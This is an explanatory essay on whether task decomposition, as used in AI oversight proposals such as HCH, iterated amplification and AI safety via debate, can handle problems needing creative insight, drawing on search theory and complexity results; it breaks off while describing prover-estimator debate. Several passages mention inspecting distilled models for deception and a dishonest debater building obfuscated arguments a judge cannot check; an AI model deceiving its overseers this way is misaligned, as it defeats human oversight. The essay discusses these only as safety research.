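# Task decomposition and problems that need creative insight

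## The question and where it came from

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into subtasks and combining their answers into an answer to the whole. It is common in offices, construction and software development. In AI safety, several proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors start from the idea that a person who cannot judge the answer to a hard question may still be able to judge the answers to many small ones, and whether they support the overall answer. These proposals can only cover problems that can be split this way, and some problems do not seem to qualify. A mathematician may think about a conjecture for a year and then, on a walk, have the idea that settles it, without being able to say where it came from. If hard research depends on moments like that, it is not obvious what small questions anyone should have assigned beforehand.

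drossbucket's *Book Review* (2019) of *The Eureka Factor*, a book by Kounios and Beeman, describes a word puzzle that people can solve either by conscious search or by insight. The task is to find a single word that forms a compound with each of PINE, CRAB and SAUCE. Some people deliberately try candidates. "Cone" fits PINE but not CRAB, "cake" fits CRAB but not PINE, and so on until "apple" gives pineapple, crabapple and applesauce. Other people look at the three words and "apple" comes to mind, with no earlier candidates that they could report.

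A group can also solve the puzzle without anyone thinking about the whole of it until the end. One person lists words that go with PINE, another does the same for CRAB, a third does it for SAUCE, and a fourth looks for a word on all three lists. Making each list is a self-contained subtask that someone can do without knowing the larger problem. However the answer is found, a verifier (a person or program that checks solutions) needs only three look-ups to confirm it.

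The puzzle is easy because its search space, the set of all candidates, is no bigger than a dictionary. The space grows much faster when a solution takes a series of choices. With *b* options at each of *d* points, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences. Ten options at twenty points give 10^20 sequences, and an exhaustive search would take about 3,000 years on a machine that checked a billion every second. People who solve such problems must skip nearly all the candidates. They do so using a heuristic, a fallible rule or learned judgement about which candidates to try first, and often they cannot say what it is.

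### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that complex thinking in general can be done the way the three helpers do it. The research non-profit Ought worked on it for several years, and its *Factored Cognition* explains it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones.

Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI in 2018, took the idea to its limit in a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a person has fifteen minutes to say whether a 300-page lease treats the tenant fairly. She doesn't have time to read the lease, but she can send out subquestions, such as "What does chapter 4 oblige the tenant to pay?" and "Which of those payments are unusual?" Each subquestion goes to a copy of herself, who knows only what the question contains or points to. The copy also has fifteen minutes and can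 send further subquestions to further copies. At every level, whoever sent out the subquestions combines the answers to answer her own question. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the result as effectively a massive tree of humans consulting each other. If everyone sends out three subquestions and the tree goes ten levels down from the top, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + ... + 3^10 = 88,573 people.

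Nobody can staff such a tree, let alone a deeper one. Its use is as a target for training.

### Iterated amplification

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or by judging how well the system performs it. Neither works when the task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, and training on an easier substitute for the real goal can teach the wrong behaviour. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for such tasks, a method that builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the imitation-based version roughly as follows.

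1. Experts break problems into smaller pieces and combine the results, and the developers record how they do it.
2. The developers train a model to imitate what an expert would do at every step.
3. Many copies of that model collaborate on a problem. This is amplification: the group can do more than one copy can.
4. The developers train a model to imitate what the collaboration did. This is distillation: a single fast model now gives the answers that the slow group produced.
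5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, each time from the stronger model.

In step 2 the model learns individual moves that people made, such as asking a certain subquestion or merging two answers, and by step 4 it is learning to reproduce the work of a whole collaboration.

Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for a human answering a question with access to a model *M*. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). (The model can take the human's place some of the time, for instance when it is confident.) In the lease example, with three subquestions per person, suppose the first model imitates one person working alone. The first round of amplification gives a person three such assistants, which makes a tree with one level below the top. The model distilled from that tree then supplies the three assistants for the next round, so the answers correspond to a tree one level deeper, although the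 person still consults only three assistants. After ten rounds, the model would stand in for all 88,573 people if every distillation were faithful, but none will be perfectly so. In Hubinger's account, the process reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

William_S also describes a variant of distillation that uses grading instead of imitation. The amplified system grades answers ("How good is answer X to Y?"), and the model learns to produce answers that earn high grades. William_S thinks this could let a system learn to decompose problems better than the people who gave the first demonstrations, but worries that it could also lead the system to behave very differently from them.

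The pieces should be small so that people can supervise the work, even though experts who talk freely and share everything they know will often get further than strangers passing notes. Ought distinguishes process-based systems from outcome-based ones. Developers build process-based systems on decompositions that people can understand, and supervise the individual reasoning steps. They optimise outcome-based systems end to end and supervise only the final results. A supervisor who sees a short question, a few subanswers and a conclusion can check whether the conclusion follows, even if she could not understand the project as a whole. Hubinger gives a related reason for hope. He argues that because HCH consists entirely of humans, and the designers can control what those humans do, it should be possible to ensure that whatever power the tree has to steer towards outcomes comes from the humans.

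Distillation is the weak spot, because a distilled model can produce an answer without showing the steps that a tree would have gone through, so it isn't automatically as open as the tree. Hubinger's version therefore has a person, assisted by an earlier version of the model, periodically inspect the new one for deception or other dangerous behaviour. The inspector starts out at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate. But Hubinger concedes that the model may become stronger than its targets if it compresses what they do, and that it has to compress a good deal for training to be affordable.

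### The question of 2018

Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), lists obstacles that he thought might make the approach fail. The first is that important parts of cognition may be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to decompose safely. For each powerful AI technique, he wanted an aligned counterpart, meaning one that tries to do what its users want, that "works nearly as well". He was starting with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, including the kind used in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

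A commenter under that post asked whether iterated amplification can recreate the human ability for creative insight, where someone has thought about a problem for hours or years and "a novel solution suddenly pops into your head seemingly out of nowhere". The commenter guessed that the brain builds and tests conceptual frameworks for the problem, and uses them with other heuristics to guide a search through possible solutions. People mostly can't introspect on how they build these frameworks, or on the heuristics they have picked up over a lifetime, so it is unclear how they could break the work down for others. The commenter left open whether amplification needs insight at all, and suggested that Ought add the problem to the tasks on which it planned to test factored cognition.

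This definition describes insight as it appears to the person who has it, with a long wait, a new solution and a missing explanation. Only the missing explanation is a direct problem for decomposition, because a person can delegate only what she can put into a question. A long wait might just mean a lot of work, which many helpers could share, and a new solution might still be the end of a chain of ordinary steps. For decomposition, then, insight means reaching a solution through a new idea, or a new way of describing the problem, that the solver did not derive by deliberate steps she could report. The word puzzle fits this definition even though it takes seconds. Bigger subtasks would leave room for a worker's unexplained hunches, and a model could learn to imitate them, but the supervisor could not check those steps. The replies to the question were largely about whether this trade-off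 can be avoided.

A tree of people can find the solution by trying every candidate, and the commenter does not deny this. The person at the top gives half of the candidates to one copy and half to another, those copies split their shares the same way, and each copy at the bottom checks a single candidate. Every step is small and easy to supervise, but with 10^20 candidates the method is useless unless training produces a way to avoid most of the work.

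The awards Christiano announced went to other objections, though one of them bears on the value of dividing work into small pieces. The commenter eric_langlois, who received $3,000, argued that a tree of workers passing messages can in effect run any computer program. Each worker may see too little to be led astray while the tree as a whole carries out a computation that nobody wanted. William Saunders added that limiting what each worker sees may make this harder to notice. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), also judged the problem of making a solver stronger by dividing up the work "less tractable than the other research problems" he had outlined.

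### What Hubinger's condition requires

Two years after the prize, Hubinger included the worry about insight in a comparison of eleven proposals for safe advanced AI. He asked whether each proposal's training objective is a good one, whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, and whether the proposal is competitive in both training and performance. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is also quite safe but does not help. He counts both kinds of competitiveness as necessary because a safe system that takes too many resources to train, or that cannot do the work, leaves the world about where it would have been without it.

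Hubinger treats insight as a question of performance competitiveness. He writes that imitative amplification would not be performance competitive if trees of humans cannot replicate intuitive flashes of insight and the tasks that people want advanced AI to solve require such flashes. Both conditions have to hold, and he does not assert either one. A tree without flashes of insight could still be competitive if it reached the same results by slower, more explicit means.

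Hubinger also says the method should be performance competitive as long as a human can always break down a task she cannot solve herself into easier subtasks. He adds that this only has to be true of the sort of person who would supply the training data, not of an arbitrary untrained person. That makes the condition easier to meet, since people can learn to decompose problems. But the condition is weaker than it seems. Halving a list of candidates always produces easier subtasks, and a person can always do it when the candidates can be listed and checked. If that counts, nearly any problem with a verifier meets the condition, including those that would take 3,000 years.

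### Existence, discovery and cost

Much of the disagreement about insight and decomposition becomes easier to follow once three questions are kept apart.

A theorem with a finished proof can usually be decomposed, at least for checking. A mathematician can set the proof out as a series of lemmas and give each one to a different reader, together with the definitions it needs. For problems with a finite list of candidates and a verifier, exhaustive search is itself a decomposition, so merely showing that one exists is easy. If eric_langlois is right that a tree of workers can run any program, then any problem that a program can solve can also be solved by dividing the work among them.

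The lemmas of a finished proof are visible because someone has already had the idea. The person at the top of the tree has to choose her subquestions before she knows the answer, and choosing the right lemma may be most of the insight. She can ask a copy what approach to take, but then the copy has to come up with one or ask someone else. As the commenter noted about introspection, the experts who are best at choosing often cannot explain how they do it.

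In iterated amplification, running the whole tree once can take an exponential number of steps. Training in rounds may take far less computation, because each round only has to extend what the last model can already do, and running the distilled model may take even less. A tree that is impractical to run in full can therefore be worth imitating, provided that what the model learns on small problems reduces the search on larger ones.

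## When splitting a search makes it cheaper

Dividing a search among helpers doesn't reduce the number of candidates to check. Suppose a problem requires 40 choices between two options, and only one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences works. If a thousand helpers divide the sequences evenly, each has about 1.1 billion to check, and together they do as much work as one person would alone. They finish sooner, but ten more choices would multiply the number of sequences by 1,024, and the helpers would then take about as long as one person would have taken on the original problem.

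Now suppose that the 40 choices fall into four groups of ten, and that someone can check each group without knowing how the others are set. Each group has 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, so the four groups need at most 4,096 trials, which one person could do. Dividing the original list into shares of 1,024 would take about a billion helpers.

The difference grows with the size of the problem. Eighty choices in eight separate groups take at most 8,192 trials, twice as many as before, while the undivided list has about 10^24 entries. Montgomery and Durfee, who studied teams of problem-solving programs at the University of Michigan, separate the effect of dividing a problem from the effect of working in parallel. They start from earlier results by Craig Knoblock and Richard Korf, which showed that breaking a large problem into smaller ones can reduce the search from exponential to linear, so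 that doubling the problem only doubles the work. If different agents then solve the smaller problems in parallel, the time to a solution can fall further, to logarithmic. A tree of people who keep halving a list of candidates gets only the benefit of working in parallel.

### A safe that clicks

Searching the four groups separately takes so little work because someone can tell when one of them is right. Simon (1962) illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations, and a thief who tries them blindly will go through about half of them, fifty billion billion, before the door opens. Simon then supposed that the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting. The thief can now set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

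If a thief and nine accomplices each took one dial of the safe, each would have a small, self-contained subtask. But without the clicks, nobody could tell when their own dial was right, and the ten of them would have to try whole combinations. Splitting the search saves work because the clicks give feedback on partial solutions. A verifier that judges only complete solutions, as the door does, is not enough to make the split worthwhile.

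Imperfect feedback can still help. Suppose each dial clicks at the correct setting and at one wrong setting. The thief has to try all 100 settings on every dial, which takes 1,000 tries and leaves two candidates per dial, or 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. She opens the safe after about 2,000 tries at most. A heuristic that is wrong half the time can remove almost all of a search, as long as it rarely rejects the right answer and someone can check the finished solution.

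Simon thought that people prove theorems in much the same way. They transform axioms and known theorems into new expressions, and continue or give up depending on whether each one seems to be progress. They also reuse methods that worked on similar problems. He concluded that human problem solving, including the most insightful, involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity".

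If he is right, an insight is the result of a selective search, and there is no separate process that a tree of assistants would have to reproduce. His evidence came from about five years of work on how people and programs prove theorems, solve puzzles and play chess, which is rather little to support a claim about all insight. Even if the claim is true, the person doing the selecting may be unable to tell a helper what to look for.

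### Subgoals that stay solved

The safe is also unusually easy because turning one dial never moves another. Many problems have recognisable partial solutions that interfere with each other. Korf distinguished these cases in his work on search and planning in the 1980s.

Subgoals are independent when the plans for reaching them do not interact. Imagine four small puzzles in separate trays, each with three possible moves at any moment and each needing five moves. Someone who treats them as one big puzzle has twelve possible moves at every point and needs twenty of them, which gives 12^20 sequences, or about 4 × 10^21. Many of these are the same moves in a different order. If she takes the trays one at a time, she has at most 4 × 3^5 = 972 sequences to try. In general, if *n* independent subgoals divide up the moves and the length of the solution equally, a search of size *b*^*d* becomes

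*n* × (*b*/*n*)^(*d*/*n*).

*Planning as Search* (Korf, 1987) describes this kind of saving. Splitting a search reduces both the number of options at each step and the number of steps. Most of the saving comes from having fewer steps, because the size of the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Serializable subgoals can interact, but the solver can reach them in some order without ever undoing one she has already reached. Stacking blocks is the standard example. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the solver starts by putting B on C, A is at the bottom of the pile and she has to take the pile apart to reach it. If she starts by putting A on B, she later has to take A off again to move B. Korf (1985) points out in *Macro-Operators* that this conflict comes from the choice of subgoals, not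 from the blocks themselves. If "C on the table" is added as a subgoal, the solver can put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, without undoing any of them.

Rubik's Cube is Korf's example of non-serializable subgoals. The obvious subgoals are to get each small cube into its place, but after the first few are in place, the solver generally has to move them again to position the rest, as in every published solution that Korf knew of. He also looked for an easily computed measure of how close a scrambled cube is to being solved. He used the 2 × 2 × 2 version, which has only 3,674,160 states, few enough for a program to find the true distance of each one from the goal. The average is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. He then tested four plausible measures, including the number of small cubes already in the right position and orientation. None had any positive correlation with closeness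 to the goal, and the states that looked nearest to solved were farther from the goal than average. A good measure may still exist, but Korf thought that any useful one would probably be complicated.

People still solve the cube by learning sequences of twists that disturb the finished part and then restore it with one more piece in place. The solver therefore never loses progress from one sequence to the next. Korf calls such a sequence a macro-operator, or macro, and wrote a program that finds macros by search and stores them in a table with one column for each subgoal. The table can be small because the number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of states is their product. With ten subgoals and 100 cases for each, 1,000 macros would cover 10^20 states.

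This only works on problems with a property Korf calls operator decomposability. A move may affect several parts of the puzzle at once, but its effect on each part must not depend on the others. The solutions can also be longer than necessary, in the worst case by a factor equal to the number of subgoals.

Sometimes it is enough to make one subgoal bigger. *Notes on Search* (1989), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, considers the 15-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one empty square. The whole puzzle has about ten trillion reachable positions. A player who places the tiles in order has to track at most two tiles and the empty square at a time, which leaves 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 positions to tell apart. But suppose 1, 2 and 3 are in the top row, the corner beside them is empty, and the tile below the corner is not 4. While 1, 2 and 3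 stay where they are, only that tile can enter the corner, and it can only leave the way it came, so the player can't get 4 into place. She has to move 3 again, or treat 3 and 4 as a single subgoal from the start.

### Parts that interact a little

Most large tasks are somewhere between the trays and the cube. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect each other weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, although the rooms still differ. After a few days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

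In such a system, each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next. For people working on parts of a task, this would mean that each can work alone for a while and then needs only a summary from everyone else.

Splitting saves less when the parts of a problem interact more strongly. Suppose that four of the 40 choices affect every part of the problem and the other 36 fall into four groups of nine. The solver can go through all 2^4 = 16 settings of the shared choices and solve the four groups separately for each one. That takes at most 16 × 4 × 2^9 = 32,768 trials, eight times as many as when no choices were shared. If 20 choices affect everything and the remaining 20 form four groups of five, the maximum rises to about 134 million. That is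 still far below 1.1 trillion, but each additional shared choice enlarges the part of the problem that can't be split.

Simon says that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though he concedes that they are very few of all conceivable systems. He explains this with the example of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One has to start over after each interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units at a time into larger ones, and loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon argues that, in the same way, complex things made of stable smaller things have had time to evolve, while most others have not.

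The argument is plausible for organisms and firms, but it gives much less reason to expect near-decomposability in an open mathematical problem, which did not have to form from stable parts. Some problems are also hard by design. For example, safe makers try to prevent clicks that would let someone find the combination one dial at a time.

People do well at problems that split into nearly separate parts when they can see those parts. One example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Hélie and Pizlo report in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?* that people shown a map of 20 cities draw a nearly optimal tour in about a minute, although there are about 10^17 possible tours. With 60 cities they take about three minutes. Hélie and Pizlo favour the explanation that people see clusters of cities, decide on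 an order for the clusters, and then work out a route inside each one. The parts are nearly separate because a poor choice inside a cluster adds little to the total length. People are also solving an easier problem than the one they were set, since they find a good tour and not necessarily the shortest. They struggle when the distances no longer behave like distances on a map, so that good local choices stop adding up to a good tour.

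### Where the subgoals come from

In all these calculations, the solver already has her subgoals. Korf notes that, in a trivial sense, even Rubik's Cube has serializable subgoals, each of which is to get one move closer to the goal. Anyone who followed them would never have to undo anything. But the only way Korf knew to tell whether a twist brings the cube closer was an exhaustive search, or a table of its results, so finding this perfect decomposition takes as much work as solving the problem without it.

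Programs can sometimes find better subgoals for themselves. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines the "width" of a planning problem as roughly the number of facts that a planner has to track together. Its search procedure uses no heuristic about which states look promising, and its running time grows exponentially with the width rather than with the size of the problem. Many standard test problems have a small width when the goal is a single fact. When the goal is a list of facts, the same procedure splits the list into subgoals and solves them. This is good evidence that choosing subgoals doesn't always take insight. But the goals in these problems are already written as lists of separate facts, such as which package should end up in which city. A conjecture is a single statement, so someone has to work out the list first.

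Memory seems to have a lot to do with how people make this choice. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the choice using Minesweeper, a game in which numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares hide mines. Their boards had 12 to 19 squares left to solve, which allows between 4,096 and 524,288 arrangements of mines, far too many to hold in mind.

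In their first experiment, 114 people solved the squares in an order set by the researchers. Half the boards used an order that kept memory demands low, and half used a less helpful one. Squares that had already been answered stayed marked on the board for some players, but the marks disappeared for others. Players were less accurate at first in the less helpful order. Keeping the marks made no significant difference at first, but players without them got worse relative to the others as the game went on. So the same squares are harder in a less helpful order, and a solved subtask helps less if the solver has to remember the answer.

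In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order and could see only a three-by-three window that they moved with the mouse. They marked 92% of squares correctly on average. The researchers compared their play with a model that processes one clue at a time, keeps a list of the arrangements still possible, and drops the subproblem when the list is about to exceed its memory limit. The model fitted best with a memory of about 14 bits, and its predictions became much worse when the researchers removed the limit.

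The players and the model found workable subproblems by looking for what they could handle next, without needing a plan for the whole board. That is encouraging for a tree of people with fifteen minutes each, because it suggests that choosing subtasks can itself be broken into small decisions. But the numbers on a Minesweeper board show exactly which squares constrain each other, and each board had one solution that a player could deduce. In research, finding out which parts of a problem constrain each other is often most of the work.

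A solver can split a search without knowing the right subgoals in advance if her list of guesses is good enough. Suppose the 40 choices now form a path, and three milestones divide it into stretches of ten. She has 100 candidates for each milestone and can recognise a milestone when she reaches it. She searches ten choices ahead from the start and from each of the 300 candidates, which takes 301 × 1,024 = 308,224 trials. Her guesses can be very poor and still save trials, since she would need about 360 million candidates per milestone to do worse than exhaustive search.

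But the list has to include the right milestones. Korf's program could find its macros with about as much computation as solving one scrambled puzzle without them, and the macros then worked on every other scramble of the same puzzle. Someone facing an open problem for the first time has only similar problems to base her guesses on. If the solution depends on an idea nobody has had, perhaps because the usual description of the problem excludes it, her list may not include the milestone she needs, and searching more thoroughly between the others will not find it.

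## What complexity theory says about trees of assistants

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. It settles one of the three questions about decomposition by showing that a tree of assistants who each do a little routine work can, in principle, solve a huge range of problems, including many with no known fast method. But the proofs allow the tree to be astronomically large, and most later theorems that limit the solver's work assume the solver already has the answer.

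### Finding and checking

The standard classes contain yes-or-no problems. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. One example is deciding whether two towns on a road map are connected.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Suppose an engineer has 60 switches and wants to know whether any setting of them meets all of a few hundred conditions, such as "switch 4 is on or switch 17 is off". If someone gives her such a setting, called a witness, she can check it in minutes. To find one herself, she may have to try 2^60 settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every list of conditions.

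PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*. In the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, each class includes the ones before it. For example, a program can solve any problem in NP with polynomial memory by trying the possible witnesses one at a time and reusing the same space. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP. Most believe that P is also smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

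If P equalled NP, finding a witness would be nearly as easy as checking one. The engineer could use a fast program to check whether any solution has switch 1 on, set the switch accordingly, and then do the same for switch 2. After 60 checks she would have a complete setting. Each check would settle one switch, just as each click of Simon's defective safe settles one dial. The same method would find mathematical proofs of any reasonable length, since a program can check a formal proof line by line.

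The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has remarked that creative leaps would have no special value if P equalled NP, since anyone who could recognise a good solution could also produce one.

P probably does not equal NP, but this doesn't imply that creative leaps achieve something that step-by-step work cannot. If no fast general method exists, people who have creative leaps don't have one either, assuming that brains can't do what computers can't. The classes also describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, while a mathematician wants to prove one theorem of a fixed size, which may be far from the hardest case. The general form of the engineer's problem is among the hardest in NP, but a commenter under Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) pointed out that he could solve any such problem with fewer than ten conditions. He also pointed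 out that he could not multiply a trillion numbers together, a task in P.

### A tree for any problem in PSPACE

Suppose the engineer's switches become a game. Two players take turns setting them in order. The first player wants all the conditions to hold at the end, and the second wants at least one to fail. The first player can force a win if this statement is true:

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … ∀*x*₆₀ φ(*x*₁, …, *x*₆₀)

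φ is the list of conditions, ∃ means "there is a value of", and ∀ means "for every value of". A list of 60 settings is no longer enough to prove a "yes", because the first player needs a reply to everything the second might do.

A tree of people can decide whether the statement is true as follows.

1. The person at the top sends one copy of herself the statement with *x*₁ on, and another copy the statement with *x*₁ off.
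2. Each copy does the same with the next variable that has no value yet.
3. A copy who receives a statement with all 60 values filled in checks the conditions and answers yes or no.
4. Everyone else waits for two answers. If her variable came with ∃, she answers yes when at least one of them is yes. If it came with ∀, she answers yes only when both are.

A two-variable example is the statement "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, both (*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*) hold". The copy with *x* on gets two yeses, because both conditions hold whatever *y* is. The copy with *x* off gets at least one no. The person at the top needs only one yes, so she answers yes.

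The copies at the bottom answer correctly because they only check conditions. Each copy above them answers correctly if the two answers from below are correct, so the answer at the top is correct too. No copy sees more than the conditions and up to 60 values. None needs a creative insight, even to choose subquestions, because each takes the next variable.

This covers all of PSPACE because, by a standard theorem, a program can translate any PSPACE problem into a statement of this kind in polynomial time. The translation works by guessing midpoints. A computer gets from one memory state to another in a million steps if it can reach some middle state in half a million steps and get from there to the last state in another half million. After about twenty rounds of halving, each question concerns a single step. The milestones of a long search work in much the same way, except that the tree has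 no list of promising candidates and tries every possible middle state.

The tree for the switches is 60 levels deep. If the group worked through one branch at a time, no more than 61 people would be busy at once, so a small memory is enough. But the tree has 2^60 leaves, or about 10^18. A million copies of a model working in parallel, each taking a thousandth of a second per leaf, would need about 36 years.

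Replacing every ∀ in the statement with an ∃ gives the engineer's original question. The tree then becomes an exhaustive search, so the theorem doesn't reduce the computation needed to solve the problem.

### How far HCH reaches

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extended this kind of argument to several proposals for training AI, including imitative amplification. He treats the person as a polynomial-time program that can consult a model, and assumes that training has made the model optimal. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes the optimal model answer correctly, even if she can't verify the answer herself.

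The result for HCH depends on what the people in the tree can send each other. In weak HCH they exchange ordinary text of polynomial length. In strong HCH the text can also contain pointers to other text, which can contain more pointers, so a short message can refer to an unlimited amount of material.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. Each person simulates one step of a computer and passes the computer's entire memory to the next copy. In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he removed the need to write out the memory. A person gets a question such as "What is the machine's state at step 5,000,000, and which symbol is it reading?" She works out the answer from the state and a few symbols one step earlier, so she asks copies about those. The questions stay short even when the computation is exponentially long, because 100 digits are enough to number 10^100 steps. With pointers,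 strong HCH can solve every yes-or-no problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. This matches eric_langlois's claim, in the 2018 prize discussion, that a tree of workers can run any program.

Actually building these trees would take an enormous number of people. In the proof for EXP, each question about one step leads to at least two questions about the step before. If every question went to a new copy of the person, a program that takes 1,000 steps on an ordinary computer would need more than 2^1000 copies. Hubinger's assumptions avoid this problem because the model is already optimal and the person gets each answer from it immediately.

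Another commenter objected that no physical machine is likely to solve problems outside P, so no real model will be optimal in this sense, and arguments about optimal models may not apply to real ones. The commenter who had compared the ten conditions with a trillion multiplications replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, much as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

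Hubinger's proofs answer the objection that small, self-contained questions limit what a tree can compute, but they give no reason to expect that a model trained with a realistic budget will find a solution that seems to need insight.

### Debate replaces the tree with one path

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that keeps the person's part small. It trains two AI agents to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the game with switches, one debater (Alice) sets the ∃ variables and the other (Bob) sets the ∀ variables. After 60 moves, the judge checks only the resulting setting. If both debaters play perfectly, this check gives the same answer as the whole tree would have.

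They proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The judge does little work, but perfect play requires knowing which moves win, and in the worst case finding them may take about as much search as the tree does. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2^*n*. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then gives a count for half of that range, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge tests. With *n* = 100, this takes about 100 rounds of easy arithmetic. But Alice has to know the count before the debate starts, and the best method the paper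 cites takes roughly 2^50 steps.

Debate may have an advantage over amplification when good subquestions are hard to find. Amplification takes its subquestions from people or models that imitate them, while a debater can learn by trial and error which points defeat its opponent, even if no person would have thought of them. Irving and colleagues also suggest that amplification could get the same advantage if developers trained the model that asks the questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers. Training would then have to find the decomposition, and it might not succeed. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

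*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can do even less. It counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to read. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a logic circuit with a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to see which gate Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that, for essentially everything in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This result is about human time. The debaters are again assumed to be all-powerful, so it doesn't limit the computation needed to find the answer.

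### When the solver has limited time

A debater with limited computing power can lose even when he knows that his opponent is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows Bob that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. Alice splits the possible factors into ten equal ranges and says that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten again. After six rounds, he has reached one of a million small ranges, at most two of which contain a factor.

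Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In test debates between people about physics questions, they found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument whose flaw the other side could not locate. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters can check. This shrinks the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to roughly NP, with some randomness allowed in the checking.

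A valid decomposition can make a problem harder, and this affects amplification too. Correct answers to Alice's ten subquestions would settle whether the number is prime, but the subquestions are far harder than the original question, which a quick test can answer. If a person in a tree splits the question this way and the model gives her ten confident but unreliable answers, her conclusion may be false even though every step looks reasonable. She might have to expand the whole tree to find out, so small steps don't guarantee that anyone can check the result.

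### Doubly-efficient debate

One remedy, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have one debater, Alice, write out a full record of her computation. The other debater, Bob, points to a step he believes is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice can't hide a mistake because Bob can find it by going through the record himself.

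If the computation takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, this is about 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. This can hold even when people's judgements vary, as long as small changes in those judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, the judge asks several people and compares the result with her prediction.

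The theorem covers the work the honest debater does to carry out a procedure given in advance. It covers much less when Alice has to come up with the solution, because it limits her running time only "given a witness w". In the caffeine example, she might have to devise and justify the plan for the review. The plan and its justification are then the witness, and the theorem does not limit the time she spends finding the plan. For an open problem, that search may be nearly all of the work.

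The method also needs a record of manageable length that people could check in full if they had enough time. A solver that has learned a good shortcut may reach its answer much faster than it can write out such a record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some form of debate could handle problems that have no such record without requiring too much computation from the honest debater.

### Prover-estimator debate

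*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol designed to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges the last claim. Alice earns more the further Bob's estimates are from the truth, provided she gets the direction right.

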